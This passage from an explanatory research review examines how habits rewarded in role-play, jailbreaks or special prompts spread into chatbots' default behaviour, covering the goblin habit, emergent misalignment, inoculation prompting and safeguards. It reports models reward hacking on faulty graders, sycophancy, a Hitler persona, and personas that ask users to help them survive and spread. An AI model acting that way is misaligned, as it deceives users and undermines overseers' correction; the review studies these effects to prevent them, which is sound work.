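The dot product of the two directions is positive if similar changes to the weights would make both replies more likely, and close to zero if the replies depend on different weights. A habit learned in jailbreaks or role-play therefore spreads to plain chats only if the directions overlap and no other training data counteracts the change.

In an invented example, a model shows a habit in 5 percent of role-play chats and 0.1 percent of plain ones. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit in role-play by 20, and a tenth of the change in log-odds carries over to plain chats. After two rounds, the habit appears in about 95 percent of role-play chats but only 0.18 percent of plain ones. The model then has little left to learn from role-play that users liked, so the carryover would slow too. The habit would become a common default this way only if much more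 of the change carried over, or if training kept adding role-play in which the model did not yet show the habit.

Whether role-play carries over into default behavior may depend on what a reply implies about the chatbot's character. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training adjusts one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a cruel line is weak evidence about the Assistant's character if the user asked for a villain, but strong evidence if the user asked a plain question. This would help explain why the context of a request helps keep a behavior from becoming the default. It also suggests that a character similar to the Assistant, such as an AI that gives advice, would carry over more easily than a pirate.

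### Liked replies as examples for the next model

A company that switches to a new base model has to train that model in the assistant's manner. If engineers include some of the old model's replies that users liked among the training examples, the new model can learn the old one's habits early in this training.

A jailbreak or role-play can change the default in this way only if the reply looks like ordinary good behavior in the collection, either because the request is missing or because the same habit also appears in liked replies to plain requests. A new base model may be more susceptible than an existing chatbot because it has not yet learned refusals or a manner of replying that the examples would have to override.

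Imitation can also pass on an old model's faults when the training data includes the earlier conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on logged replies from older GPT models and the turns before them. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 81.9 to 73.2 on following instructions. These replies had not been chosen for user approval, and users had been dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations, so training on replies that users liked would probably do less damage.

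Replies can also reach the next model through the public web, without passing through a company's rating data. People post striking replies, often without the messages that led to them, and developers later collect web pages for pre-training. The next model then learns from these replies how chatbots talk.

### More role-play in the training data

The shift in prompts toward role-play matters more when some context is missing. In the earlier invented log of a million replies, role-play and jailbroken chats supplied 20,000 of the replies and 200 of the 1,180 likes. Suppose one in ten of these chats loses the request that set it up. The full log then has 2,000 examples that look plain but aren't, about 0.2 percent of all those that look plain. Among the liked replies, 20 of the 1,000 that look plain aren't, or 2 percent. Selecting liked replies for training has made these misleading examples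 ten times as common, even though the company stores its chats the same way as before.

Extra role-play in the training data also strengthens any effect of shared weights, because the model trains more on role-play and less on the plain chats that maintain its default behavior. Quotas for each type of conversation would limit both effects if the company can still recognize role-play after shortening the chat.

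### What could carry over

Tone is probably the easiest trait to carry over into default behavior. A warm or playful manner suits almost any request, so a reward model is unlikely to favor it only in role-play, and other rewards seldom oppose it. Meta AI learned a cheerful manner from users' heart reactions, and that manner spread well beyond role-play. However, Han and colleagues trained on all kinds of conversations, so the change may not have started in role-play.

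Companies are more likely to prevent or catch a drop in refusals, because they train and test for appropriate refusals. The drop is most likely to last where both the safety reward and the tests have gaps. It is also hard to interpret, because companies want fewer refusals of acceptable requests, as Meta did for its AI characters. To show that jailbroken chats caused a decline in appropriate refusals, a company would have to retrain the model without those chats and check whether the refusals came back.

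A persona includes a manner, a name, and claims about itself, such as that it is conscious or wants to survive. Each of these can carry over into default behavior without the others. A model might pick up a character's mystical vocabulary and still describe itself as an ordinary chatbot.

### Personas that claim to have awakened

The most discussed example of a spreading persona comes from Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI. The characters they described, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, tended to write about spirals and recursion, claim to be self-aware and encourage users to spread messages that would awaken more of them.

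Lopez found almost no such cases from before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the start of April. This points to the GPT-4o update of 27 March more than to the flattering one in late April. Many users attributed the cases to ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, but OpenAI announced that feature on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

If Lopez is right that GPT-4o was nearly the only model to adopt such a persona without being asked, its default may have changed. But the evidence is thin, because Lopez found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a "seed", a prompt shared by other people to bring out such a persona. Lopez describes most seeds as similar to jailbreaks, with a description of the desired character. A few worked on GPT-5 about half of the time. A persona that needs a seed is still a response to a prompt rather than default behavior.

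The link to approval training is conjecture. Lopez had no access to OpenAI's training data, and a collection of Reddit accounts leaves out everyone who met such a persona and ignored it. Romantic and sexual role-play did not appear to be a risk factor for users, which doesn't support the idea that such role-play was the source. One commenter showed similar themes in the output of older models, including a Llama 2 text from 2023. Another suggested that each model may have a latent tendency toward this state, which a seed merely triggers. Both comments point to pre-training as a possible source.

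The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the essay pays too little attention to what users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to share its messages, even if they are dull to read. A heart on one of these messages could then express concern for the supposed being, but a reward model would still count it as approval of the text.

Raymond Douglas argued in *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* (March 2025) that personas could spread without any ratings. A model can produce many characters, and people publish the ones that catch their attention. The published text shapes the next model's training data and what users expect from chatbots, which makes the same characters more likely to appear again.

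Douglas compares a character often called Nova, which asks users to help it survive, with an invented one called Stella. Both believe they are conscious, but Stella denies it and asks the user to delete the chat. Even if Stella were as common as Nova, few people would hear of it, and little of its text would reach later models. This process favors characters that attract attention, including ones that most readers dislike. As evidence that it is already happening, Douglas notes that Llama models can reproduce "Sydney", the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. This shows that a published persona can enter a later model, but not that it becomes its default.

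In a follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona can therefore sound kind, or even be kind, while the pattern that produces it spreads in harmful ways. He also says that if these personas still look much alike in late 2026, with no distinct variants for different platforms or audiences, that would be evidence against strong selection.

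A commenter on the follow-up connected the theory to approval training. A model trained for engagement or upvotes might first learn to produce spiritual-sounding nonsense when a conversation was already heading that way, then learn to steer susceptible users toward such conversations. Only the second step would change the default, because the user would not have asked for such content. The commenter thought that step would be moderately easy to learn but offered no experimental evidence.

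### Stories about scheming AIs

Users also ask for fiction in which an AI deceives its creators, and some of these stories get a thumbs-up. Such a story is not evidence that the model itself is scheming. Anthropic compares language models to actors or authors who can portray many characters, and an author can invent a convincing liar without deceiving anyone. If the training example keeps the user's request, it directly teaches the model to write such stories well.

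The fiction would affect the model's conduct only if the model used the character's strategy in a real task. This could happen if the request for a story was missing from the records, so that a first-person plan to deceive looked like the Assistant's own. It could also happen if the model treated stories about AIs as information about its own behavior. Researchers at Anthropic classify this kind of effect as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model changes its behavior because of facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention.

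The experiment by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gives some reason to take the first possibility seriously. Their model cheated more after training on text that discussed passing faulty tests, even though every solution in the data was honest. But that text was the model's own reasoning about the same kind of task. A story about an AI escaping from a laboratory is much less similar to what a chatbot does when it books a table or fixes a program.

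A direct test would compare two models trained the same way, except that one also learned from the stories users liked. Both would get ordinary tasks, with no request for fiction, that gave them a chance to deceive the user, such as a booking that fails without the user seeing it. If the model trained on the stories hid the failure more often, it would have carried the deception from fiction into ordinary tasks.

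## Has behavior rewarded in one context spread to others?

OpenAI has documented one case of this spread in a released product. From late 2025 its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, and the company traced the increase to a reward for an optional ChatGPT personality. Experiments published since 2025 help explain why a behavior learned under one prompt only sometimes spreads to others.

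### The goblin habit

ChatGPT used to let users choose a personality called Nerdy. OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct the model to act as a nerdy, playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also designed a reward to encourage this style during training.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs of ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" appeared in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

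Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt explained part of the difference, but not why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Mentioning a creature had apparently become an easy way to sound playful.

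OpenAI built this reward itself, and it did not come from user votes. User complaints helped expose the habit. The case is therefore evidence of how a rewarded behavior can spread between contexts, but it doesn't show what users reward.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI found that the use of creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in replies written without that prompt as in replies written with it.

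Goblins did not become equally common everywhere. If goblin mentions rose from 1 to 3 percent of Nerdy replies, the same proportional rise could take them from 0.01 to 0.03 percent of other replies. Because these rates are so low, nearly all of the change in log-odds would have carried over to the other replies. In the earlier invented example of shared weights, only a tenth of the change carried over.

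Reusing the model's outputs could spread the habit. Some of the replies that scored well for playfulness contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. When engineers used the model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning, they trained it on the habit again. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

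OpenAI did not say whether the reused replies kept the Nerdy prompt. Any reused without it would have taught the model to mention goblins when answering ordinary requests.

OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so its explanation is an inference. Another change that made the model more playful in general could also have raised mentions of the creatures with and without the prompt. But the audit compared replies to the same tasks and found a reward that favored those mentioning the creatures, which makes OpenAI's explanation the most likely.

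### Why the next model still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favored these words and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

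Employees noticed the references to goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI suppressed them by adding an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. This took effect without retraining, but the habit remained in the model's weights. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back.

By then, goblins were part of the model's default behavior. Retiring the personality could prevent new replies in that style, but not undo what the model had already learned from earlier ones.

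### Broad effects of narrow training

The goblin habit spread without changing much else. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior can also cause other kinds that aren't in the training examples, an effect called emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained security flaws, which the user had not asked for and the answers did not mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 percent of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, and the figure rose to 65 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts to evoke programming.

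The training had evidently made the model behave badly in general, and more so in the original context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models usually learn both the general behavior and the stronger, context-specific one, because each makes the model more likely to produce the training examples.

Even harmless examples can have this effect. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, but training on popular tastes did not cause this. One possible explanation is that the odd answers made the model more likely to take on a malicious character. If so, training on an eccentric role-play reply that users liked could affect more than the model's style, especially if the training example leaves out the role-play request.

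### Instructions that absorb a behavior

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit such effects. Engineers add an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capital letters is a simple example. Their prompt calling the model malicious limited the broader harm from training on insecure code, on the unpopular tastes and on a collection of reward hacks.

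Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four small training tasks. Each dataset taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

| Model | Training examples | Instruction added in training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on this test | Less cheating and more correct solutions |
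| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high score | Give reviews about ambiance higher scores | The best wording restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Praise for users who solved a math problem correctly | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with a small loss of math accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Write a mean reply | Lower harassment scores with four of five wordings |

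Every training example for the first task was a cheat. Even so, with two of the four instructions, the trained model solved problems correctly more often than before training. It could still learn to write valid Python from those examples.

The instructions that worked best were generally those that had most strongly brought out the bad habit before training. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the habit and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen model cheat before training, so this test could not identify the good ones. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Wichers and colleagues replaced "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction for the math task, it became much less effective.

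Part of the benefit may come from training with any fixed prompt that is absent when the model is used. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research by Riché and Warncke that supports this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues also tried four unrelated instructions, such as one about code formatting, and these worked much worse than requests to cheat.

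### Jailbreak text as an inoculation

A user's jailbreak left in a training example should act as an unintended inoculation prompt, because a successful jailbreak makes the forbidden reply likely. Wichers and colleagues found that this property predicted good results.

Real jailbreaks are more varied and less explicit than the instructions in these experiments, which usually described the bad behavior openly and were the same in every example. One dataset resembles real jailbreaks more closely. In it, users ask in many different wordings for insecure code for an innocent reason, such as preparing a course on secure programming. The replies contain the same code as the dataset that made GPT-4o misaligned.

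When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these conversations, almost none of its answers to plain questions were misaligned. When they added similar language about preparing a class to the questions, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. The same training had little effect on GPT-4o with either kind of question. Including the user's reason in the training conversations had thus kept misalignment out of ordinary conversations, but it had also made GPT-4.1 more likely to give misaligned answers when a question came with similar language.

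### When contained behavior returns

Triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and about 3,000 ordinary ones. The model then called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as the Hitler answers. In a second version, every training example also carried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs of this version, the model almost never called itself Hitler when the instruction was absent.

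But when the instruction was present, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time. In some runs, it also did so at high rates when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that contained an invented marker for quarantined material. On tests similar to the training data, the misalignment rate was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.51 with a prompt about quarantine and 0.43 with a prompt about simulation. Prompts that negated the original instruction often had the same effect.

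Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, may be a better predictor than wording of which prompts trigger the suppressed behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back when the activations it produces are similar to those from the inoculation prompt. A jailbreak stored in the training data could therefore make the model more vulnerable to other jailbreaks that are worded quite differently.

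Inoculation can also make a model more willing to misbehave when a user asks it to. This happened in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became more likely to follow harmful instructions unrelated to its training.

Mixing in ordinary training data similarly limits the spread, without any special instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chats in various proportions. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code in the data and 25.0 percent with 90 percent.

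A topic in the user's message can trigger misaligned answers, even without a request for misbehavior or a system prompt. In one dataset, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. A version of GPT-4o trained on one fish recipe for every four others gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

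Chat logs normally contain many more ordinary conversations than jailbroken ones, so this kind of containment is likely. It is less certain that later training removes the rest. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 percent of questions asked with the coding prompt, but that was about ten times the rate without it.

### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

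Inoculation adds an instruction to existing training examples. In recontextualization, the model writes a reply under one prompt, and engineers then train it as if it had answered another. The effect depends greatly on which way they change the prompt.

| Prompt when the model replies | Prompt in the training example | Effect on later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages cheating | No encouragement | More cheating |
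| Discourages misbehavior | Permits misbehavior | Less misbehavior |

The second row shows the method as 2025 research introduced it, according to Dubiński and colleagues. It teaches the model to behave well even when its instructions permit bad behavior. The first row shows what a company does by accident when it removes a jailbreak before training on the reply.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions from which they had removed a prompt that encouraged cheating, and the model cheated more afterward. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained on dishonest solutions with the prompt left in. One commenter called the comparison misleading, because leaving the prompt in teaches the model to cheat when told to. That is a fair objection to using the comparison to judge which solutions are worse to train on, but the comparison also shows that leaving the prompt in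 offset much of the harm from dishonest solutions.

Hidden statistical patterns in GPT-4o-mini's replies, which would affect only closely related models, can't fully explain the effect. The researchers trained several other OpenAI models on the same honest solutions, and each cheated more when the researchers removed the prompt than when they kept it. GPT-4o-mini's written reasoning is the more likely cause, although most of it looked innocent. In a random sample of ten replies, the researchers judged two to be clearly suspicious and one borderline.

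### Results in reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The goblins came from reinforcement learning, where a model can discover a habit that nobody demonstrated.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers used inoculation to reduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent in a setting based on the company's own training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Anthropic's risk reports as evidence that the company also used the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

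Two features of Anthropic's training may have helped. Its model learned from replies it had just written under the same prompt, and it reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both with fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the inoculation prompt present at testing, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to open questions were misaligned after training on another model's replies, compared with 11.6 percent after training on its own. In a separate test, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on replies with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

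Logged chats differ from Anthropic's setup because an older model usually wrote them. Anthropic's researchers also inserted the instruction into finished examples and fine-tuned the model on those. The model still became misaligned, especially on longer tasks with tools.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got weaker results with inoculation in reinforcement learning. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any solution that came with its own passing test. The model learned to cheat under a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer. The table shows how often it cheated with that prompt and three others, for each training prompt.

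| Prompt in the test | Trained with the programmer prompt | Trained with a prompt that permits cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% |
| No system prompt | 41.8% | 23.3% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| Do not cheat | 53.6% | 39.1% |

After standard training, the model cheated about as often when a prompt forbade cheating as it did with the training prompt. Permitting cheating during training lowered the cheating rate under all four test prompts, but the results varied widely between runs, and the model lost most of its accuracy gains.

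The contrast with Anthropic's result is smaller than it looks because Anthropic measured the broad misalignment that followed from reward hacking, while Zhao and colleagues counted the cheating itself. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' instruction prevented broad harm, but the model still wrote insecure code.

### Distance from the default character

Zhao and colleagues also used goblins to study which prompts keep a trained behavior from spreading to other contexts. They generated replies to thousands of varied requests, with a goblin in every reply, and fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on them. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, most of which assigned a character, such as an angel, a merchant or a person with amnesia. They repeated the process with sycophancy, reward hacking and unusually short reasoning, producing 120 fine-tuned models in total.

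Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their average with no added prompt. They used this as the distance between the prompt's character and the default one. The greater the distance, the more the trained behavior tended to stay limited to the prompt used in training. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

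When Qwen was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. It mentioned goblins in 56 percent of replies with the training prompt and 39 percent with others. The habit spread much less when the training prompt came from the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy personality, with a gap of about 62 percentage points. The Nerdy prompt by itself therefore doesn't explain why goblin mentions spread beyond that personality in OpenAI's models.

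Earlier training may be part of the reason. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to do the same with a character prompt. The figures below are averages over three character prompts.

| Training on goblins | Mentions with the character prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
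| With a character prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a character prompt raised mentions under other prompts by about 22 points when the model already had that habit by default, but had almost no effect on them when it didn't. If creature words had already entered OpenAI's ordinary training data through reused replies, later rewards for Nerdy could have spread the habit in the same way. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used fine-tuning and OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

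Training in one habit could also make a different habit spread more. When a model was first trained on goblins without a system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under character prompts spread more to other prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the character prompts and the others shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A company that trains in several stages could therefore find that a harmless change to the model's default behavior makes an unrelated habit harder to contain.

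Adding ordinary replies to the training data, by contrast, reduced the spread. When the researchers trained Qwen on goblins with the helpful-assistant prompt but also included its original replies without any system prompt, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39 to 4 percent. The model still learned the habit under its training prompt.

All of these contexts were fixed system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default matters in the same way when a user builds up a character over several messages, as people often do in role-play.

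### From goblins to jailbreaks

The goblins, GPT-4o's flattery and Meta AI's goodbyes are public cases in which training changed a chatbot's default behavior. None shows approval signals turning a user's jailbreak into default behavior. The goblin case comes closest because the behavior began under a special prompt, but OpenAI wrote both the prompt and the reward.

The experiments suggest that some jailbreaks are more likely to spread than others. Spread is less likely when the jailbreak sets up an elaborate villain, stays in the training example and makes up a small share of the data. It is more likely when a user gives a plausible excuse and the model complies in its usual helpful voice, because that is closer to the model's default context. The risk rises further if the company stores the reply without the excuse or if the model already complies with some similar requests.

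Goblins also had an advantage that harmful compliance usually lacks, because no other reward appears to have counted against them until OpenAI investigated.

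## Which safeguards work, and where do they fail?

GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit because OpenAI found the cause only after the model's training had started. Safeguards work best if they stop a habit before it reaches the next model's training data. Companies can apply them when they select chats, decide what to reward and test a model for release.

### Limits on votes per user

Limiting how many votes count per person keeps a few enthusiasts from dominating the data. In a hypothetical log, 100 people each give hearts to ten replies and 990 people each give a heart to one, so the 100 enthusiasts supply about half of all the hearts. If the company counts at most two hearts per person, their share falls to 17 percent, but the limit also discards 800 of the 1,990 hearts, or 40 percent of the data.

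The evidence for limiting how much feedback each user contributes is indirect. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from datasets of the same size when the feedback came from more users, which suggests that another vote from the same person adds less than a vote from someone new. A limit also reduces the influence of heavy users. In the study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, although heavy users may also know the product best.

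Since a limit does little about sincere votes for harmful replies, a company also has to look at the replies themselves.

### Screening chats before training

A company can have a language model screen each chat, but in the therapy simulations the trained model still became harmful by learning from the milder examples that passed. Another approach, Anthropic's persona vectors (2025), assumes that a personality trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the method needs only a written description of the trait. Researchers average the activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't, then subtract the second average from the first. They can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it from the activations to suppress the trait.

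Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a similar method to score training data for three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to pick one of two answers. For each question, they compared the activations for the answer that agreed with the user and the one that didn't:

v = average of (activations for the agreeing answer − activations for the other answer)

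They then scored each training example x by how far it lies in that direction, relative to the average of all the training data:

s(x) = (average activations for x − average activations for all the data) · v / |v|

Adding the vector to a model's activations raised the sycophancy score on 20 open-ended prompts from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3.

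For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets contained fine-tuning examples, not preference data. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. A company that screens only its ratings could therefore miss most of the sycophantic material, including liked replies that it reuses as fine-tuning examples. Within the preference data, chosen replies scored higher on average than rejected ones.

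Scoring each example takes little compute because the model only has to read it once. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain subjective writing, named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. The score may therefore partly measure warmth. If so, a strict cutoff would also remove harmless friendly chats. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the models without the high-scoring data, so it is unknown whether removing it would reduce sycophancy.

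A vector also detects only the trait researchers built it for. Before the heart experiment, Meta had no reason to build one for goodbyes.

### Doing without approval

A company could avoid these problems by not training on user approval, but that probably wouldn't get rid of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on each model after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example replies, every model already had at least 92 percent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

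These models learned from fixed datasets, so the results provide little evidence about how strong the effect of live ratings can be. Larger models that had gone through preference training also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human preferences may have had an indirect influence that the study couldn't measure.

Paid raters also tend to prefer agreement, and they know less than users about what the user needed, so they are not a neutral substitute. A company that stopped using users' feedback would also lose the kind of complaints about polished but wrong answers that made Peng and colleagues' reward models better at judging accuracy.

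### Using feedback to find failures

One compromise is to use feedback for testing but not as a training target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes one such test. OpenAI gave the new model prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether each new reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

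Flattery doesn't raise a model's score on this test, because the score depends on facts. But the company gives up whatever it could have gained by training on praise. The test also covers only errors that users notice, and people often mistake a sycophantic reply for a fair one.

Han and colleagues' proposal to hold back candidate models predicted to receive fewer hearts also uses approval only for testing. Their reward model scored ten candidates on 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta measured in A/B tests. Blocking only the worst candidates selects for approval much less strongly than releasing the highest-scoring one.

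Even this mild filter has drawbacks. Nobody had trained the ten candidates to earn hearts, so the correlation could weaken once engineers trained on the same reward model's scores. The filter could also block an update that makes a chatbot less effusive, like the one OpenAI needed in April 2025. Han and colleagues recommend combining the filter with checks of helpfulness, accuracy, instruction following and safety because, on its own, it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

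### Thresholds instead of weighted sums

When a company adds up weighted rewards, enough approval can make up for a loss of helpfulness. A threshold prevents this by counting approval only for replies that are helpful or safe enough. The example below uses invented scores, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for approval. In the last column, approval counts only if helpfulness is at least 1.5.

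| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Friendly goodbye in mid-conversation | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Adequate answer with flattery | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The threshold removes the reward for the goodbye but not for the flattery, because the flattering answer is just helpful enough to meet it. Raising the threshold to 1.8 would fix this example, but approval would then stop counting for many ordinary replies too.

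Han and colleagues suggested a helpfulness threshold for the heart reward but did not test it. Adding one would change their training considerably, because the helpfulness model would also have to score replies to the separate set of prompts used for the heart reward. A safety threshold would similarly cover any harmful requests among those prompts.

Besides requiring more computing, this wider coverage can make the scores less accurate. Han and colleagues found it important to use each reward model on the kind of prompts it was trained on. A helpfulness model trained on instructions and reasoning may give the wrong scores in companionship or role-play chats, where users give the most hearts. If the scores are too high, bad replies pass the threshold, and if they are too low, the company loses good feedback.

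### Ratings after the outcome

Companies can also wait to ask for a rating until the user knows how things turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses.

In the shopping version, a simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The customer then bought one of three options or nothing. With ordinary feedback, the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulated the outcome, so the customer could learn that the television lacked 8K resolution before rating the chatbot.

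An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by exaggerating. A rating based on the outcome removes that incentive. If the outcome is simulated, the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while lowering the value customers received. One model falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

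They then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, who rated them before and after learning the outcome. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement had a value of −1, buying nothing 0, and a suitable purchase up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
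| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two chatbots' immediate ratings was too small to distinguish from chance, so an A/B test based on those ratings could have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served people.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters when users can check the result. But language models supplied all the training feedback, and the shopping task had a clear right answer. A companion app has no equivalent outcome to simulate. Asking real users later would avoid the simulation, but answers would arrive more slowly, and many people would probably not respond.

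The experiment also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so a chatbot that talked a customer out of a good purchase would go undiscovered. The model in the booking simulations exploited a similar gap when it learned to discourage bookings.

### Sycophancy tests before release

OpenAI had no sycophancy test for releases when it launched the April 2025 update. Later results suggest that such tests can be useful, because the drop in sycophancy on an offline test was fairly close to the drop in live use. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, an online table of benchmark results, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model (a 64 percent drop) and 4 for its thinking model. A companion table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, lists drops of 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

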